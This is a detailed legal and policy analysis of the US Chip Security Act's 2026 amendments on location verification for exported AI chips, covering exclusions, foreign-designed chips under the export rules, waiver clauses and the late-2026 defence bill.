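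The sentence's wording weighs against this broad reading. It covers products "classified under" a series of control numbers "or other" similar items, so the last phrase could just mean other entries on the control list. The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills contain nearly the same phrase, but their sponsors still added a separate memory-bandwidth test that covers the H20, so they evidently didn't think the phrase was enough. A broad reading would also leave chip designers with no clear lower limit, since a chip 1% below a threshold is similar to one above it, a slightly weaker chip is similar to that one, and so on.

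Commerce seems free to choose either reading, because the amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal law on challenging regulations in court. A company could still dispute the reading if Commerce tried to penalise it, but few would want to risk a penalty to do so. If Congress wants the H20 covered, a bandwidth limit would be much more reliable than this phrase.

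### The exclusions

The June amendment excludes three groups of products:

- chips, and products containing them, that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center";
- microprocessors, such as central processing units (CPUs), that are not graphics processors "or similar products";
- network switch chips whose "dominant function" is routing traffic.

Unlike the 2025 version, the data-centre exclusion applies without any action by Commerce. It has no performance limit, so it applies to an RTX 5090 as well as to slower cards. It also restores the word "designed", which keeps Meta's MTIA chip covered by the bill.

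The CPU exclusion matters because server processors have begun to include circuits for AI arithmetic. Each core of Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, for example, can perform 2,048 eight-bit operations per clock cycle. At 2.3 GHz, which is within its normal range, the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,800, enough to meet the performance threshold in 3A090.a. Without the exclusion, the bill could have required location verification for ordinary servers.

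The exclusion depends on what counts as similar to a graphics processor. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are not graphics processors, so if Commerce treated them as a kind of microprocessor, they would stay covered only as "similar products". They almost certainly qualify, because they do the same AI calculations and compete for the same work, but the amendment could have avoided the question by saying "AI accelerators".

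Few network switch chips are likely to reach the 3A090 thresholds, because moving data requires little of the multiplication that TPP measures. The exclusion mostly prevents arguments about whether switch chips are "substantially similar" to AI chips. It doesn't exempt a rack of AI servers that also contains switches.

### Terms that don't match

The requirement applies to every "covered integrated circuit product", the term the amendment defines. The exclusions use a shorter term, "covered integrated circuit", that appears only there. On a strictly literal reading, the exclusions therefore exempt nothing from the requirement.

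A court would probably apply the exclusions to covered products. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, and the data-centre exclusion mentions "products containing a covered integrated circuit". Adding the word "product" would correct the mistake.

If nobody corrected the wording and a court read it literally, gaming cards would still have some protection. Under a separate clause, the Secretary "shall routinely modify" the definition so that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. That clause would not protect server CPUs or network switches, because their makers market them for data centres. Intel therefore has more reason than a gaming-card maker to want the wording fixed.

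The amendment also describes data-centre use inconsistently. The definition and the data-centre exclusion refer to data-centre use in general, but a clause near the end says that nothing directs Commerce to require mechanisms for exports of products not designed or marketed for "artificial intelligence datacenter use".

Suppose a company builds servers with RTX 4090s and sells them for rendering films. The definition covers these servers because they are data-centre products. They are not for AI data centres, though, so Commerce could choose whether to require location verification when the company exports them. As in the July 2025 draft, this discretion doesn't extend to reexports, so verification would be mandatory if the servers went from Taiwan to Germany.

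This difference affects few chips today, since makers advertise nearly every fast data-centre processor for AI. But a smuggler could still exploit it by labelling servers as meant for film work, even though they would train AI models just as well. Using "datacenter use" throughout would remove the problem.

### A gaming card in a server

If the exclusions work as intended, the June amendment leaves out an RTX 4090 sold on its own but covers a data-centre server built from such cards. If a data centre in Singapore then removed the cards from the server and sold them separately as used gaming cards, they would be excluded again, because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. A smuggler could therefore avoid coverage by shipping the cards separately from the server.

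The amendment still doesn't specify whose marketing counts. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has long prohibited most data-centre use, which would help the company show that it doesn't market the cards for that purpose. But some resellers fit gaming cards with coolers suited to servers and advertise them for AI work. Those cards are covered if a reseller's marketing counts, and the reseller is then the natural party to hold responsible. Otherwise they are excluded, even though everyone involved knows they are going to data centres.

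Counting the reseller's marketing fits the bill's purpose better. It would be hard to enforce, since Commerce would have to watch thousands of small sellers, but ignoring it would leave out some of the cards most likely to end up in an AI data centre.

### A workstation card with a server edition

The workstation and server editions of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell use the same graphics processor, so coverage depends on whether "designed or marketed" applies to the chip or to the finished card.

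If coverage is decided by chip, selling one server edition could bring every product built around the same chip under the bill. That would include the RTX 5090, the best-known product the exclusion was meant to protect. If coverage is decided by card, Nvidia would need location verification for the server edition but not for the workstation edition.

Applying the exclusion to the card makes more sense, because the exclusion mentions products separately from chips. The result is awkward, though, because whether the bill covers a card would depend on how Nvidia cools and markets it. The workstation edition has more than half the TPP of an H100, and a buyer can put several in a server.

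The same rule could exclude a much more powerful product, Nvidia's DGX Station. This desktop computer contains a graphics processor from the same family as the B300, one of the fastest data-centre chips on sale. The June amendment would exclude it if Nvidia sold it only for desktop use. The drafters were presumably thinking of gamers and designers when they wrote the exclusion. They could exclude only products whose main chip is also absent from data-centre products below some performance limit, or set a TPP above which the exclusion stops, as 3A090 does at 4,800. The TPP limit would have to be higher than 4,800 to keep gaming cards excluded.

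Loose chips are also hard to classify. Until a board maker mounts the processor on a card, it could go into either edition, so Commerce would have to decide whether to treat the shipment from the foundry as a data-centre product. Requiring a mechanism only on finished cards would avoid this decision but leave loose chips unprotected in transit.

### A module with a CPU and AI processors

Nvidia's GB200, which joins a Grace CPU to two Blackwell graphics processors, is covered because the exclusion for CPUs has no provision for products that combine them with graphics processors. A Grace CPU shipped separately is excluded.

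AMD's MI300A is a less clear case, but its CPU cores are very unlikely to exempt it from the requirement. It combines CPU and graphics cores in one package with shared memory, and AMD calls it an "accelerated processing unit" for data centres. An exporter might argue that it is a microprocessor and therefore excluded. But the exclusion doesn't apply to graphics processors "or similar products", and the MI300A has a TPP of about 15,700, nearly the same as an H100.

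Future chips may be harder to classify. The network switch exclusion depends on a chip's dominant function, but the CPU exclusion has no such test. As CPU makers devote more silicon to AI arithmetic, Commerce will have to decide when a CPU becomes similar to a graphics processor. With a dominant-function test for CPUs, Commerce would at least know what to measure.

### Who has to comply

Like the May 2025 bill, the June amendment doesn't specify who must provide the mechanism, although Commerce must ask for public comments on which categories of people the rule should bind. Huizenga's press release describes a duty on "advanced chip manufacturers". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the committee text, describes a duty on exporters. Either reading could lead to a workable rule, but when a server builder or distributor ships the chip, the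 two readings would put the cost on different companies.

Some companies and products are outside the mandate:

- **Fabricators.** The amendment keeps the July 2025 draft's exemption for companies that fabricate covered products without designing them. Samsung is therefore exempt when it makes another company's processor, but not for its own HBM.
- **Products in the United States.** The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirement to them, which spells out a limit that the May 2025 bill only implied.
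- **Hardware changes.** The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to mandate a location-verification mechanism that needs "physical changes to hardware". That rules out a compulsory radio or tracking chip as the ordinary way to comply.

The fabricator exemption may reach beyond chip foundries. A server is also a covered product, so a factory that assembles servers to another company's design could claim to be a fabricator. Super Micro designs its own servers, so it couldn't use that argument. Exempting contract factories seems reasonable, since they often have little control over where the servers go, but the drafters may have had only foundries in mind.

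These limits apply to what the amendment directs Commerce to do, and the amendment preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law. A foundry such as TSMC could be exempt from the duty to secure a chip and still have to tell Commerce who received it, because Commerce may ask anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported product for the information it needs to keep a register of locations and end users.

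The domestic exemption only partly addresses the cybersecurity objection to the original bill, because makers could still put the same software in every chip. The hardware exemption helps owners of older chips, who can't reasonably be expected to add a component to an A100. But that exemption also makes the mechanism easier to defeat, because an operator can remove software.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, it could require timing tests in Malaysia but accept a yearly inventory in Germany. The amendment also allows a waiver related to foreign competition. Both provisions make it harder to predict a particular exporter's obligations from the product list alone.

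### Audits and attestations

The June amendment keeps the July 2025 draft's alternatives to remote tracking, which include audits at the customer's site and attestations that every product is accounted for. These alternatives matter most for makers whose chips can't yet be authenticated remotely, because those makers could comply without redesigning their hardware or building a network of servers for timing tests.

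Attestations are less useful to a small company that sells its chips. They require a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary to keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the products, including their repair and disposal. A start-up that sells processors to a French cloud company loses that control on delivery, so it would probably need audits. Tenstorrent might avoid the issue for Blackhole cards that it designs and markets only for desktop computers, because the data-centre exclusion would cover them.

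The amendment is meant to let some foreign companies attest too, but its wording could prevent this. It accepts an attestation from any entity that the Secretary considers reliable, then requires a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary to certify that it controls the products. The French cloud company could meet the first requirement but fail the second. If the sponsors want trusted foreign companies to use this option, the control requirement should apply to whichever company signs the attestation.

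Audits have a similar gap. They take place at the customer's "approved destination", but a shipment that needs no licence may not have one. Commerce could fix this in its rule by asking the exporter to register a destination.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the audits only have to be periodic, so a customer might know the date in advance and return borrowed chips in time for the count. Random visits would be much harder to prepare for. Commerce could require them, since "periodic" doesn't rule them out, but the amendment doesn't mandate them.

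### Industry objections and Foster's account

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible. It had argued since July 2025 that many data centres have poor internet connections or none, and that successful demonstrations in controlled settings don't show that a method works for tens of millions of chips. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to test possible methods before Congress required any.

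The June text addresses much of this. A data centre with no internet connection could use audits, and Commerce would have to consult industry and assess costs before recommending a method. But the assessment would go to Commerce, not to the standards institute, and the final rule would be due within a year regardless of the results. The association can fairly object that Congress would be committing to a requirement that nobody had tested at scale. That objection is weaker than it was in May 2025, when the bill listed no alternatives and allowed half as much time.

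Some companies disagreed with the trade groups. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news story from June 2026, describes a letter in which companies backed the bill and disputed the claim that it would reduce American sales abroad. Supporters expect it to increase sales in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where verification could ease exporters' and regulators' concerns about resale to China.

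The most direct reply on feasibility comes from Representative Bill Foster, who recalls Nvidia saying privately that it could implement the measures. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* published his account on November 12 and noted that it goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly. The account is only one side's recollection, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill.

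The account is still plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

Foster also said he hadn't asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. He plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced graphics processor would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check before it could connect. That would go well beyond the June amendment, which doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions. Nvidia's alleged private assurance concerned the measures in the Chip Security Act, so it is little evidence of whether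 the stricter plan would work.

### The budget office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee version to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would do most of the work and would need the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each per year. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress.

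The office also expects "very few additional people and entities" to face penalties for export violations. This is not an estimate of how many chip makers the bill would bind. The office predicts that BIS would deny more licences and that penalties would rise slightly, with almost no effect on the federal budget.

The office's estimate of private costs is narrow too. It treats the chip security requirements as conditions of an export licence. Those conditions don't count as a new mandate under the federal law on such costs because nobody is entitled to a licence. The office counts only the cost of giving Commerce information, and only for companies that help to make, sell or transfer the chips but don't need a licence themselves. It expects that cost to stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year because the companies would already have the information.

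The estimate therefore leaves out the cost of building timing tests, hiring auditors or certifying inventories. It also leaves out the cost to exporters who need a mechanism but no licence, a group that grew in November 2026 when BIS removed the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips going to many countries. The estimate is good evidence that the bill would cost the government little, but it isn't enough to judge the industry's complaint about compliance costs.

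## Chips designed outside the United States

The 3A090 thresholds apply to Korean and Chinese chips just as they do to Nvidia's, and several foreign chips exceed them. But a chip that exceeds them is still outside the Chip Security Act if it has no sufficient connection to the United States. The bill's requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, terms it takes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which uses them for items subject to US controls. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), similarly describes the 2018 Act as letting BIS regulate items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction".

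### How US law reaches a foreign chip

Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS publishes online, sets out the possible connections. Any one of these is enough:

- The chip is in the United States or passing through it.
- A factory in the United States made the chip. US rules then follow it wherever it goes.
- A foreign factory made the product, but it contains enough controlled US content. For most destinations that means more than 25% of its value, and for a few, such as Iran and North Korea, more than 10%.
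- The product falls under a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment.

The content test matters more for servers than for bare chips, which contain few separate parts. In November 2026, BIS removed the percentage limit for one purpose. Morrison Foerster explains that a company can't rely on the limit when it knows US-origin chips in a foreign-made product will give Chinese customers large amounts of remote computing power.

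For most AI chips the foreign direct product rule decides the matter. There are several such rules, and the one for advanced computing has three conditions, according to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*:

1. The product falls under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the seven .z paragraphs for hardware.
2. It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant or essential equipment that is itself such a product.
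3. It is going to a destination, or for a use, that the rule covers.

The second condition is easy to meet. "Essential equipment" includes testing machines, so a factory doesn't have to use mostly American equipment for its chips to qualify. American companies supply machines to all the leading foundries, and two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the software that engineers use to design chips.

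In the November 2024 text, the third condition covered shipments to countries on three BIS lists, except some close partners, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2025) replaced this with "any location worldwide". BIS never enforced that rule, so the wider scope was in doubt until November 2026, when BIS repealed most of the rule but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster notes.

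This also affects American chip companies. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so US jurisdiction over a chip shipped directly from there to a German customer usually depends on the foreign direct product rule. Under the 2024 wording, that shipment would not have met the third condition unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or a similar tie. If BIS restored that wording, which it could do without Congress, the Chip Security Act could stop covering many of the shipments its sponsors want to track.

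The rule also appears to cover loose high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because its first condition cites all of 3A090, including the memory paragraph, and Korean memory factories use American equipment. A stack that SK Hynix ships to a packaging plant in Taiwan would then be subject to the EAR, and so to the bill.

### Two Korean designers

The table applies both tests to four foreign chips. The figures for total processing performance (TPP) come from the designers' published speeds.

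| Designer | Chip | Foundry | TPP | Meets 3A090? | Subject to US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, South Korea | RNGD | TSMC | 4,096 | yes | yes |
| Rebellions, South Korea | Rebel-Quad | Samsung | about 16,400 | yes | yes |
| Huawei, China | Ascend 910C | mainly SMIC | about 12,000 | yes | probably |
| Biren, China | BR100 | TSMC | 16,384 | yes | yes |

FuriosaAI's RNGD is the most borderline case. Its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, but its 653 mm² die gives it a performance density of 6.3, just above the 5.92 limit. The exclusion for slower chips doesn't apply because FuriosaAI sells the RNGD for data centres.

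The bill would require location verification when FuriosaAI's RNGD cards are shipped from Taiwan to Seoul, which is a reexport, and again when FuriosaAI sells them to a Korean bank, which is an in-country transfer. Samsung makes Rebellions' chip in South Korea, so Rebellions could sell a Korean-made chip to a Korean hospital and still need a location-verification mechanism that satisfies the US Commerce Department.

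Neither sale within South Korea would ordinarily need an export licence, but a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the buyer is located.

Korean designers such as FuriosaAI would have fewer ways to comply than American ones. The June 2026 text effectively reserves attestations for US-headquartered companies, so FuriosaAI would probably have to rely on audits or timing tests.

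The November rule favours Korean designers over some other foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption that a foundry's advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a, but only for designers that are based, or have parent companies, in places where AI chip exports need a licence. South Korea isn't one of those places, but Malaysia is, so a Malaysian start-up with a modest chip may now find it harder to have the foundry ship it as an uncontrolled product.

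### Huawei and the May 2025 guidance

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The 910B has a TPP of about 5,000, and the 910C, which joins two dies, has a TPP of about 12,000. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of the dies with equipment that includes American machines. Some of the earlier dies came from TSMC, which says it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B in October 2024.

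On May 13, 2025, a few days after the Chip Security Act reached the Senate, BIS published guidance on these chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that any 3A090 chip from a Chinese designer is probably subject to the EAR, whether a factory inside or outside China makes it, because its production almost certainly involved US software or equipment. It then identifies three points at which somebody probably needed a licence:

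- when the designer sent its design files to the foundry;
- when the foundry delivered the finished chips;
- when certain companies on the Entity List took part.

Foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. BIS has separate foreign direct product rules for some of these organisations, including Huawei, and those rules don't depend on 3A090. A slower Huawei chip can therefore be subject to the EAR without being a covered product under the bill.

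If nobody obtained the licences, General Prohibition 10 of the EAR applies. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item they know is connected with a violation. A Malaysian cloud company that installs Ascend servers could break US law without dealing with any American company. BIS listed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes the prohibition covers, and said the list was not exhaustive. Huawei's newer Ascend 950, with an advertised TPP of about 8,000, meets the same description.

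The guidance is less absolute than some summaries suggest. BIS wrote of a "high probability" and said that using the chips "could result" in penalties, whereas Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes any later dealing with them as a violation. BIS told buyers to ask their suppliers for proof of two authorisations, one for sending the production technology to the foundry and another for the finished chip. It also promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its capabilities. The law firm Freshfields compares the guidance to an industry-wide "is informed" letter, a notice BIS normally sends to a single company. The comparison is apt because a buyer who has read the guidance can hardly claim ignorance.

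The guidance appears to still be in force. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, treated it as current that August. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of General Prohibition 10*, records its adoption and no later change, though trackers can miss a quiet withdrawal. The November 2026 rule is better evidence, because it preserved the worldwide foreign direct product rule for these chips. BIS could withdraw the guidance at any time, because the guidance interprets existing rules and isn't itself a regulation.

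The effect of US controls on a Chinese-designed chip depends heavily on which foundry makes it. Biren, a Shanghai designer, announced the BR100 in August 2022, with a TPP slightly above that of Nvidia's H100. That October, just after the US introduced its first controls on AI chips, TSMC reportedly suspended production for Biren. BIS added Biren to the Entity List a year later. A Biren chip made by SMIC would probably be subject to the EAR too, since SMIC uses American machines. But SMIC, which has itself been on the Entity List since 2020, doesn't stop producing chips for Chinese customers when the US government objects.

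### Legal coverage without compliance

If the bill passes and BIS is right about the Ascend, then, read literally, the bill would require Huawei to have a chip security mechanism in place before selling a 910C to a data centre in Shenzhen, because the sale is an in-country transfer of a covered product. Huawei would ignore this. The requirement wouldn't make much sense anyway, because the mechanism would be checking whether a Chinese chip had ended up in China. Under Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, it has to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which is defined to include China.

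Commerce has more influence over Huawei's foreign customers. A data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf usually wants Nvidia chips as well, and could lose access to them if BIS penalised it for using Ascends. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project based on Huawei's Ascend servers, and the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. This was a week after the guidance, but it isn't clear how much the guidance contributed to the withdrawal.

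This threat does not depend on the Chip Security Act. If General Prohibition 10 already makes an Ascend too risky to buy, requiring location verification as well adds almost nothing. Even if Huawei installed a working mechanism, the chip would still be presumptively off limits, because the suspected violation took place during its production.

The Korean designers, by contrast, need TSMC or Samsung to make their chips, and both foundries follow US export rules closely. The June text exempts a foundry from the duty to secure a chip that someone else designed. But if Commerce puts the requirement in the EAR, TSMC would risk violating General Prohibition 10 if it shipped FuriosaAI's RNGD chips knowing they lacked a required mechanism. Commerce would therefore rarely need to pursue FuriosaAI in a Korean court.

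The bill would therefore bind allied designers fairly effectively, but it would have little practical effect on Chinese designers, even though it would legally cover them. American companies' complaint about untracked foreign competition is thus about Chinese competitors, at least while the foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope.

### The competitiveness and waiver clauses

Huizenga addressed this complaint in both of his proposed amendments to the annual defence bill. The August 2025 version, which the US House published as a discussion draft, would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule for foreign covered chips, either to prevent their diversion or to protect the competitiveness of US products. If that didn't solve the problem, the Secretary could have waived any of the Act's requirements.

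| | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of foreign chips' competitiveness | yearly, with the start date left blank | yearly, with no start date |
| New foreign direct product rule | expressly allowed | not mentioned |
| What Commerce must find before a waiver | that the rule did not deal with the volume of foreign chips | undue burden on US competitiveness, conflict with national security, and that its existing powers fell short |
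| Departments to consult | none | State, Defense and Energy |
| Notice to Congress | 7 days | 30 days |

The first step in the August draft added less than it seems to, because BIS had already had a foreign direct product rule for AI chips since October 2022. A new rule could have settled the doubt about worldwide scope, but like the old one, it would have applied only to chips produced with some US technology. If Chinese companies learn to make AI chips entirely with their own tools and software, no version of the rule will cover those chips. Commerce might also have argued that it could skip to the waiver, because the draft didn't clearly require a new rule.

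The June amendment drops the express power and makes the waiver harder to use. Commerce must make all three findings in the table and give Congress "detailed quantitative analysis" to support the waiver, though Congress doesn't vote on it. One finding is that using "any and all" of Commerce's powers under the 2018 Act "insufficiently addressed" the problem. The past tense suggests that Commerce must have tried those powers first. That can't mean every conceivable power, or the waiver could never apply, but Commerce would presumably have to show that it had enforced the existing rule against chips like the Ascend.

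The waiver also depends on a "sufficient volume" of foreign covered products "not covered by the requirements" of the Act. The second phrase is a problem for Commerce because, on BIS's own theory, Ascend chips are probably subject to the EAR and therefore covered by the requirements. An opponent of a waiver could argue that Huawei's sales don't count at all. The more sensible reading is that the clause refers to chips that escape the requirements in practice, since Huawei's chips are the obvious reason to include it. The amendment could have said "not in compliance with" instead.

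Foreign chips below the 3A090 thresholds are a separate gap. If a Chinese company sold a chip like the H20, which has low rated processing performance but fast memory, it wouldn't count as a foreign covered product, even if it took customers from Nvidia.

### Whether foreign rivals would gain

Trade groups have argued that the bill would reduce American sales abroad. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta might prefer a slightly worse chip to one that reports its location to a foreign government, and each sale Huawei won would also weaken US influence over how people use AI. Customers in China became wary of the H20 even though the bill didn't cover it, which gives this argument some support.

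Rivals can benefit only if they have chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

Even that target is small compared with Nvidia's output. At a TPP of 12,000 each, 600,000 910Cs would provide as much computing power as 200,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If a B200 sells for about $35,000, those B200s would cost $7 billion, roughly Nvidia's weekly revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. This comparison is rough because it uses a production target rather than a count of finished chips, and it leaves out the Ascend 950 and every other Chinese maker. But even if actual Chinese output were five times that target, it would match only about five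 weeks of Nvidia's revenue.

Exports are probably a small part of that output. With Nvidia largely shut out of China, Chinese companies are competing for domestic chips, so Huawei has little reason to export many. Bloomberg reported that when Huawei looked for customers in the Gulf and Thailand in 2025, it was offering only a few thousand of its older 910B chips.

Commerce would struggle to justify a waiver now on these figures. Nvidia's losses in China came from American licensing rules and Chinese restrictions, and waiving location verification wouldn't reverse either. That could change if Chinese production outgrows Chinese demand. An annual assessment is a sensible way to watch for this, although the June amendment doesn't require Commerce to publish it or specify how many foreign chips would be too many.

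The bill's supporters also argue that some buyers would pay for proof of where their chips are. The November 2026 rule makes this more plausible. It added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions and further export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are has a better case for its next licence. The June amendment also asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms.

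That benefit comes from US policy, so a buyer who needs no licence, such as a German company, gains little from proving where its chips are. It might accept the check without wanting it, because Nvidia's chips are better and the Ascend carries its own legal risk. No buyer has yet had to choose between a chip with compulsory location verification and a comparable one without it, so sales figures from 2026 can be evidence of how little Huawei has to offer abroad, but not of how much customers would dislike being tracked.

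## Late 2026: coverage in the annual defence bill

In 2026 the sponsors of the Chip Security Act tried again to attach it to the annual defence bill, this time alongside two other chip measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers licences for selling AI chips to China and other adversaries, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three, and House Republicans published a negotiated bill dated December 8. News reports describe some of the bill's licensing rules for chips, but it is still unconfirmed whether the bill requires location verification and, if so, for which products.

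### Three bills in one package

On June 17, FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking Congress to put chip controls in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The letter asked Congress to review exports of advanced AI chips the same way it reviews foreign military sales, which is the aim of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Within two weeks, Bill Huizenga and Brian Mast, the House sponsors of the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH acts, had each drafted an amendment to the House defence bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

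In the Senate, the three measures went into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July 15 press report that Banks reposted, took their inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators. It also described significant opposition in the tech industry and noted that the administration had not taken a public position on the bills. China objected within days. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

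Senate Democrats voted on July 14 against beginning debate on the Senate's defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had still not passed one. The chip package therefore probably reached the final negotiations without a vote on the Senate floor.

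The MATCH Act would have little effect on which chips need location verification, because it covers chipmaking equipment, which no draft of the Chip Security Act does. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give US partners 150 days to align their own controls, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators softened the act so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of being banned from doing so. The act could still reduce the supply of Chinese AI chips, since SMIC makes Huawei's processors with foreign equipment.

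On December 3, Senator Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the package and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement it needed.

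Scott signed off shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summed up the tracking measure as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but every known draft covers far fewer chips than that. The June version leaves out most of the processors that American companies export, including gaming cards and ordinary server processors.

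### What the December text is known to contain

The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions. Several cover subjects unrelated to defence, such as water projects and forests, but none has a title that mentions chips or export controls. Any chip provisions would have to be inside a broader division, possibly the last one, "Other Matters".

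A December 9 report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), describes two chip provisions. One caps total shipments of covered chips to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The other requires the Commerce Department to deny all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

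RIA does not mention location verification. The Chip Security Act is probably in the bill, given the agreement among congressional leaders, but its inclusion, section number and definition of a covered product are unconfirmed. The full bill on the House Rules Committee's website is a more reliable guide than the June list to whether a product is covered.

The licensing provisions changed substantially between drafts. Mast's June amendment had no 50% cap and did not name Belarus, although it let the State Department add countries under a US arms embargo. Negotiators could have changed the tracking definition just as easily, for instance by dropping the exclusion for network switches or adding a limit based on memory bandwidth.

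The cap resembles one that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in January 2026 for H200-class chips, but BIS could not lift a statutory cap on its own. The cap's effect would depend on how Commerce counts chips. If the cap applies to each product separately, and the definition includes Nvidia's H20, the limit for that chip would be close to zero, because Nvidia designed it for China and sells few to American customers. If Commerce counts all covered chips together, American purchases of B200s would raise the allowance, and the cap would hardly restrict anyone.

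On December 9 the defence bill was still a proposal, a new House bill in the name of Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. The December 8 print left its number blank. To become law, it had to pass both chambers in the same form and be signed by the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the package was much more likely to pass than the standalone Chip Security Act. Individual chip provisions could still be removed, as negotiators had done with the GAIN AI Act at this stage a year earlier.

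### The ban on the most advanced chips

The refusal of licences for the most advanced chips probably comes from a class of "restricted" chips in Mast's June amendment. The amendment would have covered a data-centre chip in either of two ways:

- It has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21.
- Its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and it meets the TPP and density limits that the amendment takes from 3A090.

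Under the first test, Commerce could never approve a B200 for China, since its TPP of 36,000 exceeds the limit of 21,000. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4. AMD's MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit.

The second test covers much slower products. A new chip with the same performance as Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card from 2023, would be restricted if it went on sale in 2026, while the H200, with about eight times the TPP, could still get a licence. The date condition stops companies from designing new chips to fit just under 21,000 TPP. But the test has no limit on memory bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's specifications would not be banned, though it would still need a licence.

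Press reports describe the ban as temporary. According to the July report, the Senate package had cut it from two years to 18 months, and Faisal gives its length in December as at least 18 months. The June amendment sets no end date for the ban, but it lets BIS change the technical limits starting 24 months after the administration gives Congress a strategy on AI competition. The "two years" may refer to that waiting period. If so, BIS could relax the ban after the 18 months with the approval of an interagency committee, but the ban would not expire.

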